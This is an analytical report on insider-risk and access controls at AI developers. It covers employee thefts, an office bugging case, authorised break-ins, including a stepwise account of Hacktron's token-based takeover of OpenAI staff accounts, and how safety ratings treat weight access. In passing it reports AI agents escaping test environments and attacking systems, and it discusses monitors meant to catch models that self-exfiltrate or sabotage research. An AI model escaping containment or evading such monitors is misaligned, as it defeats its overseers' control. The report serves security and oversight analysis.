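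It isn't clear who ordered the travel restrictions on DeepSeek employees. Asia Business Daily attributed the confiscation to the Chinese government in one passage and to High-Flyer in another, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* called the source of the restrictions unclear. The Decoder also reported that officials in Zhejiang province, where High-Flyer is based, were screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management. If the company imposed the restrictions, they are part of its own insider-risk measures and it could drop them, but if the state did, DeepSeek may have no say over whom they cover.

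NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* cites a reporter at The Verge whose three unnamed sources said the travel restrictions were meant to prevent the disclosure of confidential data, including trade secrets or even state secrets. Beijing had also reportedly advised AI researchers and business leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

The practice seems to have spread. In May 2026 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relayed a Bloomberg report that top researchers at other private Chinese AI companies also had to surrender their passports to their employers. The article dates the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026, but the earlier reports show they began at least a year before. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* links the curbs to a dispute over Beijing's intervention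 in an acquisition by Meta, which suggests the authorities worry about losing whole companies as well as documents. In October 2026 Concordia AI judged that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end open-weight releases.

All the reports on passports rely on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg's describes the restrictions as informal. Outsiders therefore have no published rule to check and can't tell how many people the restrictions cover or how long they last.

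Travel limits address a risk that file permissions can't. A researcher who knows how DeepSeek trains its models takes that knowledge abroad without copying anything, and a foreign competitor could hire them or ask them about it. The limits do much less to protect files, since an employee in Hangzhou with access to unreleased weights can send them overseas from the office. They could even make insiders more dangerous by causing resentment at work, which American guidance on insider threats lists as a warning sign.

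Travel limits also do not restrict what staff do with a model. An employee who cannot travel abroad could still use an unreleased model to prepare a cyberattack, or change a model before millions of people download it. To prevent this, a company has to limit access to its models and monitor how staff use them.

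## What have leaks, thefts and staff warnings shown about these controls?

Court cases, break-ins and staff accounts give outside evidence of how insider controls have worked at Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several emerged in 2026, after attacks by the developers' own AI agents drew scrutiny to their security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Anthropic attributed its agents' break-ins partly to a failure of operational security.

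In the cases involving people, no company has reported that anyone copied a frontier model's weights. People accessed chip designs, source code and private messages, and gained use of a restricted model. One person is accused of trying to record executives' conversations.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the infrastructure of its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking component. The thefts prosecutors described did not include the models that Google trains on these systems.

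Around June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

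Ding's job gave him access to the material, so a login check would not have stopped him. The missing control was a limit on where he could send the files. His uploads went on for 346 days. They went to Google's own cloud service, which may have made them hard to tell from ordinary work. Google's record of who was in the office was also wrong, because Ding had an intern use his identification card while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

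A background check in 2019 couldn't have found business ties that began in 2022. Repeated screening might have found them, depending on how often it was done. The draft SL5 standard's cycle of 13 to 18 months could have missed the entire period of uploads. RAND's six-month cycle would have included at least one screening in that period, though that screening might still not have uncovered talks that Ding was hiding.

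Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for trade-secret theft. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government.

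On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, about as long as the copying lasted, and two years of supervised release. The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

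### xAI's lawsuits over Xuechen Li

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025 over alleged theft of trade secrets, and sued OpenAI a month later. It accused OpenAI of inducing Li to take them. US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again with an amended complaint. On 15 June she dismissed that too, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI can't refile it, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*.

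The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that the judge found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate anything. The ruling did not settle whether Li took xAI's secrets, and news outlets don't appear to have reported an outcome in xAI's separate suit against him, so that allegation remains unproven.

The case is weak evidence about xAI's controls for the same reason. xAI limits access to weights by role, which doesn't stop an engineer whose role includes access. A lawsuit can punish that engineer and perhaps recover the files, but only after the company notices the loss.

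### OpenAI's messages, shared code and staff warnings

An outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about its AI technology. The hacker read employee discussions but did not reach the systems that held the GPT code and user data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. OpenAI has since said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means that access to any company account would have been enough to expose details of GPT-4.

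OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not notify the public or the FBI, according to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?*, a summary of New York Times reporting. The company believed the hacker had acted alone, without state backing. The public learned of the intrusion from the press in July 2024, about 15 months later. No prosecution has come to light.

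Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion he shared the memo with some board members, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried in November 2026. The intrusion partly supported his argument, since someone outside the company had read its research discussions, but it did not establish that a state was responsible.

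Reuters also gave the fullest account of what an ordinary OpenAI employee could see. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to the code could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Much of the research documentation was also on GitHub and Slack.

The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, who would have needed weeks to understand it. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so a permission unchanged since 2022 gives an employee, or whoever takes over the employee's account, more useful access than it did then.

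One of Reuters' sources agreed with OpenAI that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Reuters cited only OpenAI for the claim that the shared repository does not contain the weights.

Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for new weaknesses. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

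The most serious warnings concern testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times investigation *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

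The two employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than an account from memory. OpenAI's agents later escaped from their test environments. Better monitoring might not have prevented that, but the employees had identified the right weakness. Their warning had also reached people who could act on it, whereas what one OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 did not.

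OpenAI told the Times that it takes security concerns seriously and needs to move faster. It told Reuters that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed competition for the pattern and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is a former employee's opinion, but it fits the reply the two employees received.

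### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent.

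The alleged preparation began about six weeks before the device appeared. In an affidavit described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), the FBI alleges that Alfozan asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which rooms could hold six or more people and where external partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design an encrypted recorder. The FBI believes Alfozan installed the device on 28 September.

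OpenAI then put a camera in the room. It filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, according to the FBI, and the same day security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any file on the recorder's memory card, so it is unknown whether the device captured a conversation. The company fired Alfozan and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). That statement covers activity that a file system can log. Those logs would not show a recording of a strategy meeting, which a thief could carry out on a memory card.

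Some controls worked. Staff found the device within about two days, and OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the device and identify the employee. Other controls were missing or weak. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but if the footage is what the FBI says it is, that rule did not keep Alfozan out. The room had no camera inside when the device was placed there, although nearby cameras had recorded him close to the room on ten days in September.

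Prosecutors say he also asked the internal assistant about meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company Humain. If an assistant can answer any employee's questions about executives' meetings, it gives every employee access that least privilege, read strictly, would deny to most of them. Fortune asked OpenAI whether these prompts had triggered an alert before staff found the recorder, but had not received an answer when it published.

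Prosecutors also allege that he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI initiative, and that his phone held photographs of equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that executives had met government officials in the bugged room around the time someone installed the recorder. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted that authorities have not publicly established that the Saudi government directed anything or received any information.

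Alfozan's lawyers said the electronic devices investigators found at his home monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box. They also pointed to his long residence in the United States. A magistrate judge refused bail on 19 October and set the next hearing for 6 November, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reported that, shortly after the bail hearing, the case had not yet gone to a grand jury and Alfozan had not entered a plea.

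### How outsiders got inside

Outside researchers have shown how an insider's access can serve someone who has never worked at the company. Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI staff accounts in July 2026, in under 72 hours according to Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*. Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI* dates the attack to 25 July. It worked in steps:

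1. OpenAI's public help forum ran on software from another company, Discourse, and employees could sign in with their ChatGPT accounts.
2. The forum converted uploaded images with a component that had a flaw. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, helped the researchers find it, and the newer Claude Opus 5 helped them turn it into a working attack on the forum's server.
3. The server gave them login tokens, small pieces of data that tell other systems a user has already signed in. A weakness in OpenAI's own login system let them use these to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts.
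4. The accounts led to internal systems. Hacktron told Reuters that it had reached the shared code repository.

A security key would not have helped at the third step, because a token stands for a login that has already happened. Reports differ on how far the researchers went. Punto Informatico wrote that they stopped once they saw that the tokens could give access to internal code, while The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reported, as Reuters did, that they reached a repository. In either case, OpenAI's broad internal access made each staff account more useful to a thief.

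OpenAI fixed its side within 14 hours, cancelled the tokens and reduced the forum's permissions. The researchers were taking part in its bug-hunting programme, so this was authorised testing, not a crime. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, initially told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone so far, Frenkel and colleagues reported. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

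Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's systems through outside suppliers' software for sales, personnel and administration. Its researchers had spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software and failed. They then set AI agents to work on the suppliers' tools, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Inc. Russia, summarising the Washington Post's account, reported that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's frontier models.

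Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach source code or weights. The failed direct attempts are mild evidence that Anthropic protects its core systems better than its office tools, but the test was only a few days' work by one small firm. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it in early October, and that it cut off access the same day. This leaves open how much the monitoring missed.

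Cathedral was working within Anthropic's bounty programme, but Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it benefits if such findings sound alarming. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, who has no stated part in the dispute, considered the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

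RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reported that an Anthropic developer resigned publicly in September 2026, saying the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary office messaging services such as Slack.

### Contractors and accidental leaks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

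The group guessed the model's web address. Tom's Hardware reported that they knew how Anthropic had named earlier models because hackers had recently stolen data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The group therefore combined a contractor's legitimate access with information from another company's breach. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* concluded that a developer should not rely on vendors' environments to restrict a model when technical controls are available.

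CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and said it had found no effect on its own systems. This is probably the same episode as the contractor case in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Both involve Mythos and contractors, and the two weeks of access described in the Risk Report match the time between the launch on 7 April and Bloomberg's story on 21 April. No criminal charge appears to have followed.

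Anthropic had also accidentally exposed its own material in March. A badly configured publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026). Five days later, a routine update included the full source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines, and developers copied it within hours. People with valid access made these mistakes, which RAND had identified in 2024 as a large part of the insider problem. Requiring a second approval for access to weights would not have prevented either exposure.

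### What the published controls would have covered

The developers' most detailed published controls protect the weights, while these cases mostly concern something else.

| Case | What people reached or allegedly targeted | Closest published control | Why it did not prevent the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Chip and supercomputer designs | Background checks and access restrictions | His job gave him access; his outside ties began after Google hired him |
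| Messaging intrusion, OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | OpenAI had not yet published its controls | All staff could read the channels |
| Recorder, OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Executives' conversations | Staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity | No camera in the room; no public sign of an earlier alert |
| Hacktron, OpenAI, 2026 | Staff accounts and shared code | Login checks; approval for access to weights | Tokens bypassed the login; the approval rule covers weights |
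| Cathedral, Anthropic, 2026 | Messages, meeting records and personnel data | Monitoring; two-party control of weights | Monitoring caught part of it; the two-party rule covers weights |
| Contractors, Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Two-party control of weights | They could use the model without its weights |

Protecting weights first makes sense because fewer people need access to them than to code and research discussions. If OpenAI required two approvals before anyone read a colleague's code, its engineers would spend much of their time waiting.

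A company could still limit access by splitting its code by project, deleting old discussions, and restricting the channels in which staff discuss unreleased models. OpenAI's "tenting" of projects and the clearance levels that Anthropic planned in 2024 follow this approach.

The information Ding took could be worth as much as a model to the right buyer, because a company that learns how to build the supercomputer, and has the money and chips to do so, can keep training new models. Stolen weights provide only one model, which will be out of date in a year or two.

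### Why few known thefts of weights prove little

A thief can steal weights without anyone noticing, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Ding's uploads, which also left the originals in place, continued for almost a year.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to publicly announce a theft of weights. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it from journalists more than a year later.

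A rough calculation shows that a lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence of strong controls. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with weak controls has a 20% chance of losing its weights each year and one with strong controls has a 1% chance, that companies notice half of all thefts, and that half of those become public. The yearly chance of a publicly known theft is then 5% at the weak developer and 0.25% at the strong one.

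Someone who initially gives a developer a 50% chance of having strong controls should raise that estimate to only about 54% after three years without a known theft. If every theft became public, the estimate should rise to about 65%.

The outside break-ins don't fill this gap, because neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reported reaching the systems that hold weights. According to Punto Informatico, Hacktron chose to stop.

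The lack of known thefts is better evidence that no employee has published a closed frontier model's weights than that no government or competitor has obtained them. If the weights had been posted for anyone to download, researchers would probably have noticed and recognised the model. A government or competitor would have good reason to keep its copy secret and run it on its own machines.

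## How have outside raters and security analysts judged the disclosures?

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety, but their grades reveal little about insider access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies in detail. The institute writes that it cannot assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose this, so it looks at how companies assess the cyberattack risks of their own models. A high grade shows that a company publishes a lot and has a detailed safety framework, but not how many employees can open the weights.

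### How the AI Safety Index works

The July 2026 edition is the fourth, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it on its home page in early December. It takes five steps to produce a grade:

1. The institute chooses 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, governance and information sharing.
2. It collects company documents, research, test results and news reports, up to 3 June 2026 for this edition, and sends each company a survey.
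3. It sorts the evidence into grading sheets, which also quote relevant passages from the EU code and American state laws.
4. Seven independent experts grade the domains they know best, from A+ to F, against fixed standards. Each decides how much weight an indicator deserves.
5. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero. The table shows the overall results and the three domains most closely related to insider access.

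| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Previous edition, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F | F | Yes |
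| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | F | F | F | No |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall in one place, but its tables give a C, which fits the score because a C+ starts at 2.3. Microsoft and Amazon aren't in the index.

Because the evidence stops on 3 June, the grades don't reflect OpenAI's cut in standing privileges in August, Anthropic's August Risk Report or any of the summer's break-ins. The panel's grading sheets for xAI cite its August 2025 framework, which the company had already replaced with one dated 31 December.

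### Where insiders appear in the index

A rule on who may open the weights would belong under the Future of Life Institute's Risk Treatment indicator. The institute defines this indicator as covering "containment", meaning control of access to AI models, along with safeguards on released models and evidence that they work. Its grading sheet quotes the part of the EU code that lists insider threats among the things a company must guard against.

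The company entries beside that quotation don't mention any staff access rule. Anthropic's entry notes that the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but omits that these include a second person's approval. OpenAI's entry describes how the company chooses safeguards but leaves out its approval rule for research storage. Google DeepMind's entry lists the RAND levels the company recommends, and the entries for Meta and xAI are mostly about refusals, filters and monitoring of users. An expert who relied on the sheet couldn't tell that, of the five companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published an access procedure.

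Better evidence would hardly have changed the results. Suppose that reviewers counted all indicators in a domain equally and that containment made up a third of Risk Treatment, which is one of four indicators in its domain. Access control would then count for

1/3 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/72

of the overall score, or about 1.4%. Going from an F to an A on access control would add about 0.06 points. That is smaller than every gap between neighbouring companies in the table except the one between Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud. A company could let every engineer copy its weights, or let nobody do so alone, and keep almost the same place in the ranking.

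Another indicator, Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, covers models that act against their developers' wishes while staff use them. It covers human insiders only where a company includes them, as Anthropic does with its plan to have AI search central records for worrying conduct by people. The institute notes that stricter measures, such as dividing up internal access and enforcing usage rules on staff at every rank, appear in Anthropic's policy only as recommendations for the industry. It found no public monitoring plan for internal use at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

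OpenAI's entry describes a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. Another model reads the full record of an agent's work, including its reasoning, and alerts the company if the agent departs from the user's intentions or may have broken internal security rules. If an employee asks an agent to copy files the employee shouldn't have, the agent is doing what the user intended, so only the check against security rules could catch it. The value of that check depends on how well the rules cover requests from people with valid access.

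In the index, the institute also says that a good strategy for very advanced AI should include reliable protocols to prevent insiders from using superintelligent systems to seize power. Its summaries of the nine companies' strategies list no such protocols. The institute doesn't score this expectation separately because it is one of many within an indicator.

Whistleblowing gets much more attention, with 16 survey questions. It matters for access controls because an employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company ignores its own approval rule. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that their whistleblowing systems work. Reviewers also marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can discourage former staff from speaking publicly.

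Under information sharing, the institute checks whether companies publish their current and earlier system prompts. It doesn't ask who may change a prompt, although weak control over this allowed both unauthorised changes to Grok. None of the institute's main recommendations to the nine companies concerns who can access model weights. The closest is its advice that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before many of its staff have access to a model.

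### What companies told the survey

The survey is the only part of the index designed to collect information that companies haven't published. The Future of Life Institute sent out its 35 questions on 20 April 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu replied. Replying also counts towards a company's grade, because survey engagement is one of the ten information-sharing indicators.

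The survey's three questions on internal use separate "broad deployment", where many teams use a model for normal work, from "development access", where only particular teams test or develop it. The distinction is useful for studying insider access, but the survey has no question about how many people fall into either group.

OpenAI answered that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. In its plainest statement on the matter, it also said that internal use becomes a concern once a model has strong cyber abilities, "not because of misuse" but because the model might copy itself out or sabotage research. This fits OpenAI's published rules, which restrict agents far more than they restrict the employees who direct them.

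One of the safeguards the survey lists that a company might require for broad internal use is a real insider control. The company would restrict "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, and give time-limited access to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. This would apply least privilege and expiring access to the use of a model as well as to its weights. No company selected this safeguard in its published answers. Some may still have such a rule, since Anthropic and OpenAI answered in general terms instead of choosing from the list.

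Zhipu selected four other safeguards: filters against misuse, logs of all internal use kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs. This is more than Zhipu has said elsewhere about its staff's use of models. These would be strong controls if Zhipu applies them fully, but it only ticked boxes and gave no supporting evidence.

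The institute asked in more detail about outside testers' access than about employees' access. OpenAI said that at least one tester had used a model with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind said that its testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro used the model without the filters relevant to their field, and that it did not log their prompts or the model's answers. It keeps no logs to protect the testers' methods, but testers share prompts and answers where both sides agree. Outside testers are still authorised users of an unreleased model, and without logs the developer has little chance of noticing if one misuses it.

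Companies also rated how far they had carried out their own safety frameworks:

| Company | Its own description | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented | Covers only what the policy and the risks detected so far require |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | No list of what remains |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | No list of what remains |
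| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | No security measures singled out |
| Zhipu | No official framework published yet | Everything |

Google's higher self-rating doesn't show that it has the tightest controls of the five. Google recommends its example control, which prevents one person from opening the weights alone, only for models that substantially speed up AI research, and it reported no such model. It could therefore have implemented its framework fully even if any number of engineers can open Gemini's weights alone. OpenAI rated itself against a framework with different requirements, so the two ratings aren't comparable. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed any of their answers.

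### One comparison on two scales

The choice of method can reverse a ranking, such as one comparing Anthropic's and Zhipu's controls on internal use.

Anthropic leads by a wide margin on a scale that rewards published text. Its B- for safety frameworks is worth 2.7 of a possible 4.3 points (63%), and Zhipu's D- is worth 0.7 (16%).

If the survey is scored instead, with one point for each of the five internal safeguards on its list, Zhipu gets 80% because it selected four. Anthropic gets zero because it replied that its safeguards are "nuanced" and depend on the product, the type of harm and the use. Averaging the two scales would be careless, and would put Zhipu ahead with 48% to Anthropic's 31%.

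This would be a poor result, because Anthropic has described its monitoring of staff at length in other documents. It scores lower on the survey because it refused to simplify. The text score has the opposite fault, since Zhipu gets little credit for any control it runs but doesn't write about. If Zhipu's logs were complete and Anthropic's had large gaps, neither score would show it.

In a smaller reversal of the same kind, xAI gets a better grade than Zhipu in the index for safety frameworks (D against D-), because xAI has published one and Zhipu hasn't, but Zhipu scores higher overall (0.88 against 0.65). A company could raise its grade by publishing a longer framework or answering the survey, without changing any file permissions.

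### Other raters and how much they add

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, analyses and ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses some of the evidence SaferAI collected, but its own panel does the scoring. If both organisations rank the same company first, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Both used much of the same material and looked for the same things in it, so both would probably miss a control that was missing from the shared evidence.

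AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates how leading developers work to avert catastrophic risks. According to the institute, the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover Google's SL2+ level or Anthropic's rewritten policy, both from 2026. The institute uses only the site's list of technical safety research, which doesn't concern staff access.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. The institute cites the October 2023 and May 2024 editions, which both came out before OpenAI described its approval rule in June 2024 and at least a year before Anthropic presented its own rule as current practice.

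A September 2025 OECD report compares what companies told the G7 about their risk management under a voluntary reporting scheme. Like the survey, it relies on what companies choose to report.

METR's comparison of 12 safety policies, mentioned earlier, also starts from published text, so it can show only which companies have written about insiders.

The index includes the Seoul commitments of 2024 as a separate indicator. The four companies without safety frameworks of their own (Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) also earned a little credit under safety frameworks for signing joint commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic, which seems justified for insider access, since they barely address it.

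### Can a rating establish a RAND security level?

The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind for a "sound RAND-based security-level mapping", meaning that Google links each dangerous capability to a recommended security level. This is a fair judgement of how Google organised its document, but it doesn't mean that Google has reached any of those levels. The institute doesn't give any company a RAND level.

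Readers can easily mistake a recommended security level for an actual one. Rijo's September 2026 article, for example, had a headline in which Google "raises security to level 2+", but Google had raised only the level it recommends.

A RAND security level depends on which attackers a company can withstand, so a list of controls is only indirect evidence of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described temporary access that requires another person's approval, but both allow exceptions and neither has published how many people have access. Their disclosures could therefore fit either a company close to SL3 or one at SL2 with a good approval tool. An outside analyst would have to guess the missing numbers to choose between them.

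The institute could narrow the guess considerably by adding a survey question on how many people can read the full weights of a company's strongest model, with answers in bands of up to 20, 21 to 50, 51 to 100, and more than 100. These bands match RAND's caps at SL3, although RAND applies each cap to a different kind of access. A company could choose a band without naming anyone or revealing how its systems work. The answer would still be self-reported, but it would be precise enough for a former employee or an auditor to contradict.

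### Where the judges agree and where they differ

The panel and the bloggers who follow these companies agree that published commitments have become less reliable. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. This matters for insider controls because a company that must pause until its weights are secure has a strong reason to finish its security work, which otherwise competes with every other priority.

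OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an exception of this kind, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, be satisfied that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are meaningful, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets them.

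The critics differ over how much credit a detailed policy deserves when the company can rewrite it. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade of the nine, for its definitions, thresholds and accountability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the same policy a plan of action, gives less weight to the wording. His reading is the better guide to whether the second-approver rule will still exist in two years, though the panel's grade is more useful for identifying which company has written down enough for outsiders to notice if the rule disappears.

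Some companies reject the comparison. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story carried by NDTV, reported Mistral's view that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, because Mistral lets users download and modify them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. Mistral has a point about weights it has already published, but its unreleased models still need protection from insiders.

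Reviewers disagreed about how to judge whistleblowing at the companies that publish least. Some found too little to evaluate, while others counted the absence of reported retaliation in a company's favour. The same choice arises with access to weights, where most companies have published no rule and no outsider has reported a theft. Two reviewers who chose differently would give DeepSeek different grades on the same evidence.

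## Has anyone outside the companies checked the claims?

No outsider appears to have published a finding on whether a developer's rules for access to model weights work as described, though outsiders have examined several related topics. The companies that hired testers and auditors mostly kept the results private, and the reviewers who do publish have mostly studied how AI models behave.

An honest company can also be wrong about its own controls. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and ai.rud.is pointed out that the company hadn't found it earlier. A gap in an approval rule could go unnoticed for as long.

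### Tests and audits that the companies arranged

The penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) that OpenAI disclosed in June 2024 covered the research environment, which is the right place to test because it holds unreleased weights. But to check insider controls, testers need to start with an ordinary researcher's account. They could then try to open the weights without approval, get approval with a false reason, keep access after it should have ended, and copy an approved file out of the network. A tester who starts from the public internet and never gets past the login can't test any of these controls. OpenAI didn't disclose which kind of test it had bought.

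Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections mentions outside audits, also by unnamed firms. According to Anthropic, they examined its "initial ASL-3 design of controls" and produced important suggestions for improving it. A design audit can show whether a rule would work if everyone followed it, but finding out whether people did follow it requires checking records. Anthropic said it would keep engaging outsiders to review both the design and the effectiveness of its measures, but it has not published what any of them found.

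The ASL-3 standard did not cover insiders with access, so an auditor checking Anthropic against it could approve the two-party rule without considering whether the rule would stop a dishonest researcher.

Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right executives approved each Risk Report without checking any access logs. Anthropic does not commit in the policy to publishing the result.

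### What a security certificate covers

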